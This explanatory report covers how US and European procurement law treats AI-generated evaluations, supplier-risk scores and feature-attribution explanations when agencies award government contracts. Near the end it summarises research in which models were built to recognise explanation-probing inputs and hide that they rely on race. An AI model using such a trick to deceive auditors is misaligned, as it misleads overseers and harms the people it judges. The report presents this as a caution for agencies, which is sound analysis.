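# Acting on AI recommendations in government contracting when they cannot be fully explained

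## How is a government contract awarded, and where does AI enter?

Government contracting, or public procurement, is how public bodies buy goods, works and services from private firms. For large purchases, the United States federal government normally holds a competition. Firms submit bids, officials compare them, and the official who picks the winner must give reasons that a losing firm can challenge before an outside reviewer. Over the past few years, some of these officials have begun to receive summaries, ratings and risk scores from artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Often nobody in the agency can fully explain how a tool produced its output, but the official must still decide whether to act on it and defend the award if someone contests it.

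### One competition, from solicitation to protest

The rules for these competitions are in Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Part 15 is being rewritten. On September 30, 2025, the FAR Council released new wording in its *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), which agencies can adopt before a permanent rule is issued. As Panichelli notes in *Decoding a Revolution* (2026), the new text groups the rules in the order of a purchase: solicitation, evaluation and award, and what follows the award.

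Suppose a federal agency wants a contractor to maintain a research site that runs day and night. Its contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign government contracts, publishes a solicitation, which describes the work, the criteria for comparing bids, and the relative importance of those criteria. In this case, staffing counts for more than price. Bidder A offers to do the job for $50 million, and Bidder B offers to do it for $47 million.

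An evaluation board then compares each bid with the published criteria and records its findings. A weakness is a recorded flaw that raises the risk of poor performance, and a strength is the opposite. In the example, the most important entry in the board's report is that B's staffing plan lacks night cover.

The report goes to the source selection authority, the official who makes the award decision and who is sometimes also the contracting officer. The FAR requires this official's "independent judgment", and National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* predicts that future disputes will center on that phrase. The award method announced in the solicitation determines how the official may use the findings. Under "lowest price technically acceptable", B would win as long as its plan met the minimum standard. Under a best-value tradeoff, a better bid may win at a higher price if the official explains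 why it is worth the extra money. (The rewritten Part 15 adds two more methods, according to Panichelli.) The invented agency uses a tradeoff. Its source selection authority picks A because reliable cover at night justifies an extra $3 million. Without the weakness in B's plan, the official would have no reason to pay more.

The agency then notifies the losing bidders, who may seek a debriefing on how it rated their bids. A losing bidder that suspects an error can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the decision. It can protest to the agency and may later refile at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, which also rules on protests. Covington's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Seeks to Make Post-Award Agency-Level Protests More Enticing* describes changes meant to encourage more firms to protest to the agency first. A losing bidder can also sue in the US Court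 of Federal Claims. That court blocked an Army order in January 2026 because the evaluation contained too little explanation for a judge to review, as Perry recounts in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (2026).

Real tradeoffs can involve much larger sums than the invented example. Bloomberg Law's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reports that the Army turned down a $725 million offer for one that cost $55 million more. It preferred the more expensive bidder on management, the most important criterion. The cheaper bidder protested, and GAO found the Army's reasoning sound.

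Federal rules reserve the award decision for government officials. *Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026) cites the FAR provision that classes the decision as "inherently governmental", so an agency may not hand it to anyone outside government. The rules are much less definite about the work leading up to the decision. No acquisition rule specifically governs the use of AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026).

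### What the tools put in front of officials

Agencies can already use software to count pages and look for missing forms. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* distinguishes these rule-based checkers from newer tools because the checkers' logic is fairly easy to explain and defend. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to generate text themselves, can do work much closer to the board's own. One US Special Operations Command solicitation told bidders that AI might summarise their proposals, check them for compliance and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". The law firm Burr & Forman quotes this passage in *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* and objects that, in a tradeoff, those strengths and weaknesses are more or less the whole basis for the award.

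For *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, GAO convened a panel of experts that discussed research awards to small firms. One panellist suggested giving the tool a larger role. It would receive the evaluation criteria and the rating scale, pull the relevant passages from each proposal, and write a rationale for a particular rating. A human reviewer would choose the rating.

Even a plain summary can harm a bidder by leaving out its strengths. George Mason University describes a hypothetical case in which evaluators use AI summaries to help them review twenty proposals of several hundred pages each. A losing bidder then complains that the summary of its proposal omitted technical advantages described deep in the text. Such an omission is harder to catch than an invented weakness, because an evaluator can look for a stated weakness in the proposal but has no cue to look for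 a strength the summary never mentioned.

A supplier-risk score estimates how likely a company is to cause trouble, based on records such as its finances, ownership and past deliveries more than on the text of its bid. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, lists a tool of this type in its 2025 inventory of AI uses. The tool would use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past cases, to predict financial, compliance and geopolitical risks among vendors. GSA categorizes it as "pre-deployment", so the listing is evidence that the agency wants such a tool, but not that its officials rely on one yet.

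Flags for corruption or collusion mark patterns that honest competition would rarely produce. Collusion shows up across bids, for example when rivals appear to take turns winning, while fraud may show up in a single firm's documents. GAO reports that one agency already uses an AI tool to check research proposals for problems such as undisclosed foreign connections or overlapping awards. GAO also warns that fraud detectors trained on limited or skewed historical data can flag honest firms and miss dishonest ones.

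Any of these outputs can reach the source selection authority without being labeled as AI-generated. An evaluator may copy a sentence from an AI report into the working notes, the board adopts it, and the authority reads what looks like a finding by colleagues. The decisive weakness in the invented competition arose this way, when the board copied into its own report a statement from an AI report on the two bids that B's staffing plan lacked night cover.

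### Why agencies want them, and how far they have got

Agencies are drawn to AI mostly because it could save time. Some receive more than 2,000 small-business research proposals a year, according to GAO. ExecutiveGov's *Army Fast-Tracks Procurement With AI* reports that the Army drafts and reviews documents for high-value contracts largely by hand, which can take over a year. Roe and Turnipseed add that the defence acquisition workforce has shrunk and lost experience while demand for speed has grown. For one small task, typing in data from incoming files, GSA reports that staff spend 45 minutes to an hour per contract, and a planned tool is meant to cut that by 80%. Most of the generative procurement tools in GSA's inventory were still in development when GSA published it.

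The number of awards in which AI played a part is harder to determine. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses across 56 federal agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. The total covers uses from clinical summaries to call centres but excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which are not required to report.

David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors in protests, searched the civilian inventories for uses closer to purchasing. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), he counted more than 50 procurement or administrative uses of generative and related AI. One, at the Department of Health and Human Services, assists reviews and helps draft technical evaluation documents, which is close to the core of an evaluation board's job. Agencies had labelled only one of these uses, for adjudicating claims, as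 "high-impact", the category that triggers extra testing and oversight.

An agency could reasonably dispute Timm's firm view that AI help with bid evaluation belongs in the high-impact category. The official definition covers an output that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, and the agency can argue that its evaluators' own reading of the bids is the basis. That argument gets weaker as the board copies more of the AI text.

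The labelling rule does not cover defence agencies, but according to Timm, they wrote all of the few solicitations that warn bidders about generative AI. The Army has gone furthest publicly. According to ExecutiveGov, it expected to fund two AI tools for source selection in the 2026 fiscal year. It had also tried a platform called FAST TRACK on three live proposals in a competition for support services at White Sands Missile Range. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* reports that the results reached the contracting officer and members of the evaluation board. Adoption is still uneven. GAO interviewed four of the agency offices that promote small firms in contracting, and none used AI.

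### Where the opacity comes from

An output is opaque when the official cannot fully reconstruct how the tool produced it. The cause may be technical, commercial or clerical, and the remedy depends on which it is.

The technical reason AI recommendations are hard to explain is complexity. A large language model computes each word from billions of numerical values that nobody set by hand. Its developers cannot simply read those values to find out why the model applied the phrase "significant weakness" to one bid and not another, so full access to the software would not by itself solve the problem. Roe and Turnipseed describe tools that rank bids precisely without revealing which features of a bid weighed most.

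Even a risk score based on a one-page formula can be impossible for an official to explain if the vendor treats the formula or the data behind it as a trade secret, because the official sees only the score. Writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the legal scholar Jessica Tillipman includes "contractually shielded" systems among those that let an agency show what the tool produced but not why the output reflects reasoned judgment. She advises agencies, in a passage Roe and Turnipseed quote, to write into the contract a right to enough information to see how the tool applies the criteria. An agency has far more leverage to obtain that right before it buys the tool than after a protest is filed.

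An AI report may also be impossible to explain because nobody kept the records. To reconstruct it, an agency needs the report itself, the instructions the evaluator typed, the documents that went in, and the model's version and settings. The Special Operations Command solicitation quoted by Burr & Forman describes an "output-only system" and adds, "Any generated report data is not saved." Running the tool again may not help, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time and vendors often replace their models. Timm points to a worse case, "shadow AI", in which an evaluator uses an unapproved chatbot and the agency has no record of it. Saving files is easier than remedying complexity or secrecy, but it has to be done when the tool is used.

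### Explaining the tool and justifying the award

An explanation, as used here, is an account of what caused the tool to produce its output. A justification consists of the reasons that support a decision under the published award criteria. For the weakness in B's bid, an explanation would identify the passages that the model drew on, or the instruction that told it to look for gaps in the rota. A justification would have to show that the solicitation requires round-the-clock work, that B's plan schedules nobody overnight, and that avoiding the resulting risk is worth $3 million.

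An explanation of a finding and support for it can exist separately. A complete explanation might show that the model misread a table, which would remove the basis for the finding. An evaluator who opens B's staffing plan and sees no night shift has support for the weakness, regardless of how the tool reached it.

How much an official can do without an explanation depends on the kind of output the tool has produced. "B's staffing plan lacks night cover" is a checkable finding, because a careful reader can confirm or refute it from the bid documents, which might take ten minutes. "B will probably miss its repair deadlines at night" would be a prediction, an output about a future or hidden fact. Supplier-risk scores are predictions, and so are collusion flags, since bids do not disclose a secret agreement between bidders. On the day of the award, the official cannot look up whether a prediction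 is correct.

An output stating that A's night cover is worth $3 million would be an evaluative judgment because it puts a value on a feature. No outside fact could prove it right or wrong, either at the time or later. Two competent officials could agree on every detail of the plans and still disagree about how much they would pay for the night cover.

Real AI outputs tend to combine findings, predictions and judgments. A report on B might read, "Significant weakness: no night cover, high risk of missed deadlines." The missing cover is a checkable finding, the missed deadlines are a prediction, and "significant" is an evaluative judgment. An evaluator who opens B's plan and sees no one assigned to the night shift has confirmed only the finding, though the whole line may go into the board's report.

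## What reasons must an official give for an award?

The source selection authority has received the line about B's missing night cover and must now write down why A should win at a higher price. Under American law, this written explanation must show how the choice follows from comparing the contents of the two bids against the published criteria. The duty is the same whether a colleague or a language model first found the gap in B's plan. Most European rules require something similar, and Italy also gives bidders a right to learn how an automated tool works.

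### The American standard

The codified rule, *15.308 Source selection decision*, requires the source selection authority to compare the proposals against all the criteria in the solicitation. The authority may use "reports and analyses prepared by others", but the decision must represent the authority's own independent judgment. The authority must also document the reasons for any tradeoff, including the benefits that come with a higher price, but need not put numbers on the tradeoff.

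In the invented competition, one short paragraph could give sufficient reasons. It might state that the solicitation calls for staff on site at all hours and ranks staffing above price. It might also state that A schedules technicians overnight and B does not, so under B's plan a breakdown at 2 a.m. would not be dealt with until morning. The official would then conclude that avoiding such delays justifies the higher price, without having to calculate that night cover is worth exactly $3 million.

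A document stating only that A scored 92 and B scored 85 would not be enough. A reviewer could tell that the evaluators preferred A, but not which features they preferred or whether the solicitation allowed those features to count. The evaluators might have favored A because they already knew the firm, for example. *Subpart 15.3* of the FAR also requires criteria that support "meaningful comparison and discrimination" between proposals, and two totals don't show what the evaluators compared.

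When a losing bidder sues, the Court of Federal Claims applies the standard of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. The judge decides only whether the agency acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, not who should have won. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* takes the test from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. The agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Tillipman also cites two procurement cases that apply the idea to awards. Under *Information Sciences* (2007), an official may adopt the evaluation team's analysis if the decision also contains an independent rationale. Under *Serco* (2008), the official must do more than "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of the proposals.

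### How the Army lost *Eleit*

*Eleit Technology v. United States*, the January 2026 case in which a judge blocked an Army order, shows how easily an award can fail this test. According to Perry, Eleit and a rival, LogiCore, both received an "Acceptable" technical rating. In their worksheets, the evaluators mostly repeated the solicitation's definition of that rating. They recorded no strengths or weaknesses, and noted only that each bid adequately covered every section of the work "at a minimum".

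The Army had said in the solicitation that it would choose the offer with the "greatest overall benefit" and count technical features for more than price, so a pass-or-fail check was not enough. Because the worksheets recorded no difference between the two bids, the source selection authority had nothing to weigh against price. The solicitation also required that any experience a firm cited be less than five years old. LogiCore had cited much older work, and the court could not tell whether the evaluators had applied the limit.

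Setty (2026), in *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract*, reports on what appears to be the same case and writes that the court found a "substantial chance" that the protester would have won under a proper evaluation. The Army's choice of LogiCore may have been sensible, but the file did not show whether it was.

The Army had used a streamlined procedure, outside Part 15, for ordering from pre-negotiated government price lists. The court held that the APA still required a rational connection between what each firm offered and the rating it received, so an official cannot avoid giving reasons by choosing a simpler way to buy. Having a tool write the worksheets would not help either if it produced a fluent paragraph under each heading concluding that the bid "meets requirements", because the judge still could not see what in the bid had earned the rating.

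### Which version of the rule applies

Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 crosswalk*, which compares the old and rewritten rules, shows that the section on the source selection decision has moved from 15.308 to 15.205. An official drafting an award decision today may have to use the new text, which applies agency by agency through "class deviations", or standing permissions to depart from the codified FAR. Agencies had 30 days to adopt each model text after its release, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

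In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, Koses (2025) told General Services Administration staff to follow the new text in all procurements from November 3, 2025, but let contracting officers decide whether to amend the provisions of solicitations that were already open. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the deviations. The old 15.308 was still in the codified regulations in January 2026, according to CustomsMobile's unofficial copy, *15.308 Source selection decision*. The old text probably matters most for older competitions, including those now reaching the courts, and for any agency that has not switched.

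The government is now turning the temporary text into permanent regulation. The White House budget office announced the first of three batches of proposed rules in June (OMB, 2026), and Part 15 followed in the second batch on September 18. Comments were due on October 19. Wiley notes that the FAR Council has given no date for a final rule.

None of the main changes to Part 15 listed in Koses's memorandum is specific to the award decision, though he says the list is not exhaustive. Even if the rule on that decision were loosened, officials would still need reasons that a court could follow, because the arbitrary-and-capricious test comes from a statute, which the FAR Council cannot amend. In *Eleit*, failing that test was enough on its own for the Army to lose.

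A proposed change to the definition of "deficiency" could cause errors at an agency that uses AI. Under the old definition, a proposal had a deficiency if it failed a requirement in a material way, or if its weaknesses together made the risk of poor performance unacceptable. National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026) explains that under the proposed definition, a proposal has a deficiency if it fails to conform to a material term of the solicitation, such as quantity or delivery. If a tool's instructions still contain the old definition, the tool may apply the wrong test to B's staffing plan, and an official who adopted its label would repeat the error.

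In late October 2026, industry and legal experts were still urging the FAR Council to set standards for AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### What losing bidders receive in Europe

In the European Union, an authority owes its reasons directly to the losing bidders. Under Article 55 of the 2014 directive on public procurement, a firm that submitted an admissible bid can ask in writing why it lost. Within 15 days, the authority must name the winner and describe the "characteristics and relative advantages" of the winning bid. "Relative" implies a comparison, so an EU authority running the invented competition would have to tell B that A's plan covers the night and B's does not. Citing A's higher score would probably not be enough, because a score is the evaluators' judgment of a bid, not one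 of its characteristics.

This duty may change. The European Commission included a revision of the procurement directives in its work programme for 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would have to agree on any new law, so officials still work under Article 55.

The United Kingdom has replaced its EU-derived rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which has governed most new procurements outside Scotland since February 2025. Before publishing an award notice, an authority must send an "assessment summary" to every firm whose bid it assessed, whether or not the firm asks for one. The accompanying regulations require the summary to give the bid's score on each criterion and explain that score using relevant information from the bid. A losing firm also receives corresponding information about the winner's bid, within limits that protect confidential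 material.

The British rule addresses unexplained scores most directly, because it requires a reason drawn from the bid for every score. But an authority could easily appear to comply by using a language model. Such models write short explanations of scores well, and could produce a full set of summaries before anyone had read the bids closely.

American bidders learn an agency's reasons mainly through debriefings and protests. The proposed rewrite of the FAR's protest rules would also give a firm that protests to the agency a redacted copy of the decision document, according to National Law Review.

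### Must the official explain the tool as well?

These duties require an official to justify the award, not to explain how the software works. Tillipman accepts that *State Farm* does not require an agency to disclose every step of its thinking.

In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority need not publish its method for scoring and ranking bids in advance, as long as the method does not change the published criteria or their weights. The court added that an authority should normally settle the method before it opens the bids. An evaluator who rewrote an AI tool's instructions after seeing the first ratings could therefore break this rule, even if the criteria stayed the same.

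An official who checks a finding against the bid still cannot tell whether the tool examined both bids equally closely. Suppose A's plan leaves weekends uncovered and the AI report does not mention it. The comparison would be unfair even if every statement in the report about B were true. The official can fix this without access to the model by checking both plans for the same gaps, but that takes longer than confirming a single sentence.

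Another essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues for more than this. It says that when agencies use AI in writing regulations, the spirit of the APA requires "at bare minimum, information on how the model was trained". Agencies and courts could then begin to assess whether training had exposed the model to improper factors. The same worry arises in procurement if a tool learned from past evaluations that favored incumbents. But the essay proposes a way to read the APA for regulations, not for contract awards. Training records would also be of limited use in a dispute over one finding, because a judge could not learn from them whether B's plan has a night shift.

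Italy is the main exception to the idea that a well-justified award is enough. Its rules grew out of a dispute over an algorithm that the education ministry used to assign teachers to posts after a 2015 reform. Some teachers ended up far from home, in places they had not asked for, and could not find out why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held in judgment 2270 that a public body may automate such decisions but that the algorithm must be "knowable". The people affected must be able to learn who designed it, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. Judges must be able to review all of this.

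In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court accepted that public bodies could use algorithms in discretionary decisions as well as mechanical ones. It added two requirements, that a person must be able to check and overrule the result and that the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also refused to let software makers invoke trade secrecy because, in its view, a company that supplies a tool for public decisions accepts the transparency that goes with them.

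Article 30 of Italy's 2023 public contracts code applies these principles to procurement. It encourages authorities to automate their work where possible, including with AI. Bidders have the right to know about any automated decision process that concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A person must be able to check, confirm or reject the result. An authority that buys or develops such a tool must secure the source code, the documentation and anything else it needs to understand how the tool works. It must also publish a list of the tools it uses. Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general statute on AI, extends similar duties to the rest of public administration.

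In Italy, then, B could ask how the tool works even if B's staffing plan plainly lacks a night shift, but it is less certain how much B would learn. The teachers' algorithm followed fixed rules, so an expert with the code could in principle trace how it assigned a single teacher. Even full access to a large language model's code would not allow this. An authority could hand over the tool's instructions, its input documents and a description of its role, and argue that these amount to meaningful information about its logic. It could also argue that a summary which evaluators read alongside the bids is not an automated decision process at all. Under a strict reading of Article 30, many language models would be unusable for bid evaluation, while under a loose reading authorities would need little more than good records.

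An older EU rule requires authorities to disclose an algorithm. In an electronic auction, bidders submit improved prices or other values, and software automatically re-ranks the bids each time. Article 35 of the 2014 directive requires the authority to disclose the formula beforehand. It also bars electronic auctions for intellectual work, such as design, that automatic methods cannot rank. When people rank the bids, the directive requires the authority to give reasons instead. If an evaluation board adopts an AI rating without reading the bids, the process looks much more like an electronic auction, but there is no formula to disclose.

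The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does little to fill that gap. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the listed uses include recruitment, exam scoring, individual credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, but not bid evaluation. The entries on credit and benefits concern people, not companies competing for contracts. A tool that rates companies' bids is therefore not high-risk merely because an authority uses it for that purpose. An authority that used AI to choose individual freelancers would need to look more carefully, because the employment category also covers access to self-employment. The Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions also depends on the high-risk list, so a losing company could not normally use it.

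### Adopting a judgment that nobody made

The file in *Eleit* contained too few reasons, but Tillipman is more worried about files that contain plenty of reasons, none of which came from an official. She imagines an understaffed source selection authority whose AI assistant rates the proposals, drafts the narratives and recommends a winner. With a deadline close, the official reads through its fifty-page report, finds no apparent errors and adopts it as the agency's decision.

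This file looks far better than the Army's, with ratings, comparison tables and pages of argument. But if a judge asks why A's advantages were worth the extra money, the official can only repeat what is in the report. Tillipman argues that the requirement of independent judgment then has no content, because nobody in the agency decided which differences between the bids mattered. She expects the agency's lawyers to produce the real reasoning for the first time in court, by working backwards from the result.

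She thinks ordinary pressures make this likely. A polished draft is hard to turn down when staff and time are short. Agencies also have little leverage over vendors. A 2025 executive order directs them to buy commercially available products wherever practicable, and the government's largest civilian buying agency has signed cut-price deals with leading AI firms on standard commercial terms. Such terms often restrict access to the documentation and logs that would help an official understand an output.

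An agency lawyer could reasonably reply that source selection authorities have always relied on reports that other people wrote. In *ATSC Aviation* (2019), which Tillipman cites, the Court of Federal Claims said that the authority "does not need to duplicate the extensive analysis performed by the Evaluation Board". Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own purchasing rules, in *Subpart 2015.3*, the contracting officer selects an offer after reviewing the evaluation panel's recommendation. Nobody asks the official to reconstruct each panel member's thinking. A human evaluator can also choose a rating by instinct and find respectable reasons for it afterwards. Since the law accepts this from people, the lawyer could argue, there is no reason to hold software to a stricter standard.

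Tillipman accepts the history but distinguishes human evaluators from proprietary tools. An official can ask a human evaluator what a comment means, challenge a doubtful rating and ask the evaluator to reconsider. If someone protests the award, the evaluator can explain and defend the judgment. With a proprietary tool, the agency may have neither the contractual right nor the technical ability to find out how the software weighed the bids.

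This difference hardly matters when the official adopts the statement that B's plan lacks night cover, which can be confirmed from the plan, but it matters a good deal for the word "significant". A human evaluator might say that she once ran a similar site and saw what happened when equipment failed overnight, and the official can decide whether to trust that experience. If the word came from a tool, the official has no evaluator's experience to draw on and has to judge how serious the gap is from the solicitation and the bids. An official who does so and writes down the reasons has exercised independent judgment, even if the tool wrote the first draft. Tillipman agrees that an agency could reduce the problem this way but doubts whether people will do it under pressure.

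Her proposed safeguards also focus mostly on the output. A tool should follow the solicitation's criteria, give reasons that people can read, link each conclusion to the content of a proposal, and let evaluators revise or reject its output. Her advice to obtain information about the tool by contract goes a little further, but she does not ask officials to become technologists. Her standard is therefore closer to the ordinary duty to justify an award than to the Italian duty to make the algorithm knowable.

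American courts have not settled how far "reports and analyses prepared by others" covers AI-generated text. In September 2026, the Court of Federal Claims rejected TRAX's challenge to an Army award even though parts of the evaluation closely matched an AI assessment. According to National Law Review, the judge held that "more is needed" to show improper reliance.

### Could the software make the award itself?

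An agency could not solve the problem by removing the official. A federal contracting officer is a person who holds a written appointment, which a program cannot hold, and FAR 15.308 requires a source selection authority who can exercise judgment. Tillipman also reads the APA as assuming a human decision-maker. The FAR separately bans handing the award decision to anyone outside government, though that ban does not squarely address software that an agency runs itself.

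Formal rules of this kind are easy to satisfy. The official in Tillipman's example has a valid appointment and signs the decision, so the agency has not formally delegated anything, even though the tool did all the weighing. Italy's code addresses this problem more directly by requiring a human contribution capable of rejecting the automated result. A signature alone would be poor evidence of that capability if the official had never looked at the bids.

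In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as his "minister" for public procurement and said that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders. However, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so a human officeholder remains answerable for the system. The decree does not establish that software can lawfully award a public contract in Albania.

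## How far can a supplier score be explained?

An evaluator can check a claim about B's night shift by opening B's staffing plan. A supplier score is harder to check because it condenses years of records about a company into one number, and most of those records are not in the bid. How well an official can explain the number depends largely on how its makers calculated it. A score with a public formula is the easiest to explain.

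### The Defense Department's published formula

The US Department of Defense (DoD) runs the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), which produces three kinds of rating. Price risk compares a proposed price with past prices for the same item. Item risk flags products that could endanger people or missions, or lose money. Supplier risk is an overall score for the company. NSLC Portsmouth, a Navy logistics center, publishes the method, including the arithmetic, in its *SPRS Evaluation Criteria Manual* (2024).

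The supplier score is the sum of ten factors. Four can only lower it. A company with a clean record keeps all 220 points from these four, including 100 for having no reports of suspected counterfeit parts. Good quality rankings and punctual deliveries can each add as many as 100 points. The other four factors, such as officials' reviews of past contracts, can raise or lower the score. Records count for less as they age and stop counting after three years.

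In one of the manual's examples, a company has four reports of suspected counterfeits. It loses 25 points for the first and 50 for each later one, 175 in total. Discounting the reports for age reduces the loss to 93.57 points. SPRS then divides the loss by a scaling factor, which grows with the number of contracts and product categories a company has, so that large and small suppliers can be compared. With a scaling factor of 10, the company loses 9.36 points. A small supplier with the same four reports and a factor of 1 would lose all 93.57. Some people will think this favors large suppliers too much, but because the formula is public, they can point to the exact step they object to.

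SPRS also ranks the scores and gives each supplier a color. The top 5% are blue, the next 10% purple, the middle 70% green, the next 10% yellow and the last 5% red. The system recalculates daily and the thresholds can move each time, so a company's color can change while its score stays the same. A supplier can use the manual to recalculate most of its points, but not its color or its quality points, because both depend on how it ranks against competitors whose scores it cannot see.

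DoD's rules define supplier risk as a "probability", but the formula produces points and a rank. Even if almost every supplier performed well, a percentile ranking would put some at the bottom. An official who reads "red" as "likely to fail" is therefore adding a claim that the formula doesn't support.

### What officers must do with the rating

Under the text that DoD has used since February 17, 2026, contracting officers must consider price risk and supplier risk in the award decision if SPRS has ratings for them. Officers may decide how to use the ratings, but may not count a missing rating for or against a company. They may not rely on the price rating alone to decide that a price is reasonable. When DoD finalized the original rule in 2023, it said that the ratings are not a mandatory, stand-alone evaluation factor.

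As the law firm Bradley (2025) notes, a provision that applies to most defense solicitations still requires officers to consider the ratings when they evaluate offers, and GAO has begun to rule on how agencies apply it. The provision, *Notice on the Use of the Supplier Performance Risk System* (2023), states that bidders can see and challenge their own ratings. It also lets officers consider any other relevant information.

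Under a companion DoD rule, officers are to consider the supplier score when they determine "responsibility", meaning whether a company is fit to receive a contract. According to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, the earlier text directed them to officials' assessments of the company's past contracts instead. Those assessments are now one of ten factors in the score, and often a small one. In the manual's example, four assessments together add 1.14 points. An officer who reads only the total could easily miss a serious criticism in one of the assessments, so it makes sense to keep reading them.

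For the award decision, the records behind a color are a much better reason than the color itself. "B is red" has the same fault as a bare total of 85. "B delivered 12 of its last 20 orders late" is a fact that B can dispute and a judge can follow, and the officer can then explain why lateness matters for this particular contract. (The officer still has to decide how much it matters, which no formula settles.)

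### When nobody can read the formula

The vendor-risk tool that GSA plans would learn its weights from past cases instead of having people set them. One common type of machine-learning model adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. Late deliveries might count heavily in one tree and hardly at all in another, depending on the company's size or age. An engineer with the whole model could recompute B's score exactly and still be unable to say how many points B lost for late deliveries.

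For a secret score as simple as SPRS, a contractual right to see the formula would be enough. A vendor may instead offer a list of the "top reasons" for each score. Such lists can come from feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, or "features".

The best-known methods borrow an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the agency in the invented competition buys a risk score that runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more risk, and that the model looks at only two features:

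| | Established firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | 20 | 30 |
| Late | 50 | 80 |

Supplier A is established and punctual, so it scores 20. Supplier B is new and often late, so it scores 80. We can divide the 60-point gap between lateness and newness by changing A's features into B's one at a time, in both orders. Lateness adds 30 points if it comes first, raising the score from 20 to 50, and 50 points if it comes second, after newness has raised the score to 30. It receives the average, 40 points. Newness adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it receives 20.

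For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of features without *i*. The term *v(S)* is the score when the features in *S* have B's values and the rest have the values of the firm used for comparison. The bracket is the number of points that feature *i* adds once the features in *S* have changed. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

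The answer depends on the comparison. Suppose the incumbent contractor is established but also late, so it scores 50. B is 30 points riskier than the incumbent, and all 30 are attributed to newness because both firms are late. The agency could tell B that its score is high mainly because of lateness, or that newness accounts for the whole difference from the incumbent, and the arithmetic would support both statements.

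In practice, SHAP, a popular method, compares a case with many others, usually from the model's training data. If half of the comparison firms resembled A and half resembled the incumbent, lateness would receive 20 points and newness 25. The order of the two reasons has flipped, although B and the model have not changed. An official who receives a list of top reasons should therefore ask which firms the vendor used for comparison. The list can still be useful. For example, if it shows that newness counts for a lot, the official can ask whether the solicitation allows that.

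### Where attributions break down

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

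The researchers then ran six methods on models trained on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. For a neural network trained on its seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on credit data with twenty features, which is probably closer to a supplier score. It was stronger still for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the most important words.

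When researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved the conflicts, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favorite method, or an admission that they didn't know. A contracting officer is unlikely to find a principled way to choose between explanations if specialists don't have one.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. "40 for lateness, 20 for newness" and "30 for newness" are compatible when each is read with the comparison behind it. But an official who receives one chart cannot tell what another method would have shown. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make the charts more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

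A dishonest developer can also rig the explanation. LIME and SHAP explain a model's output by feeding the model many altered versions of a real case and tracking how the output changes. Many of these altered cases look unlike any real one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes models built to recognize the artificial cases and give them harmless answers, while judging real people by a sensitive trait such as race. The explanations tended to point to irrelevant features instead of race. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

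The experiment shows that such deception is possible, but it doesn't show that vendors of supplier scores practice it. Still, it gives an agency less reason to trust an explanation that comes from the same vendor as the score. An agency could run its own test by submitting pairs of realistic company records that differ only in the feature it is worried about, such as location.

Even an attribution produced in good faith can fail to show how the model's score would change if its inputs changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP, with two properties that had made them seem trustworthy. They are "complete", meaning that the shares they give to features add up to the difference between the score and the one it is compared with. They are also "linear", meaning that when a model adds up separate effects, they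 base each feature's share on that feature's own effect.

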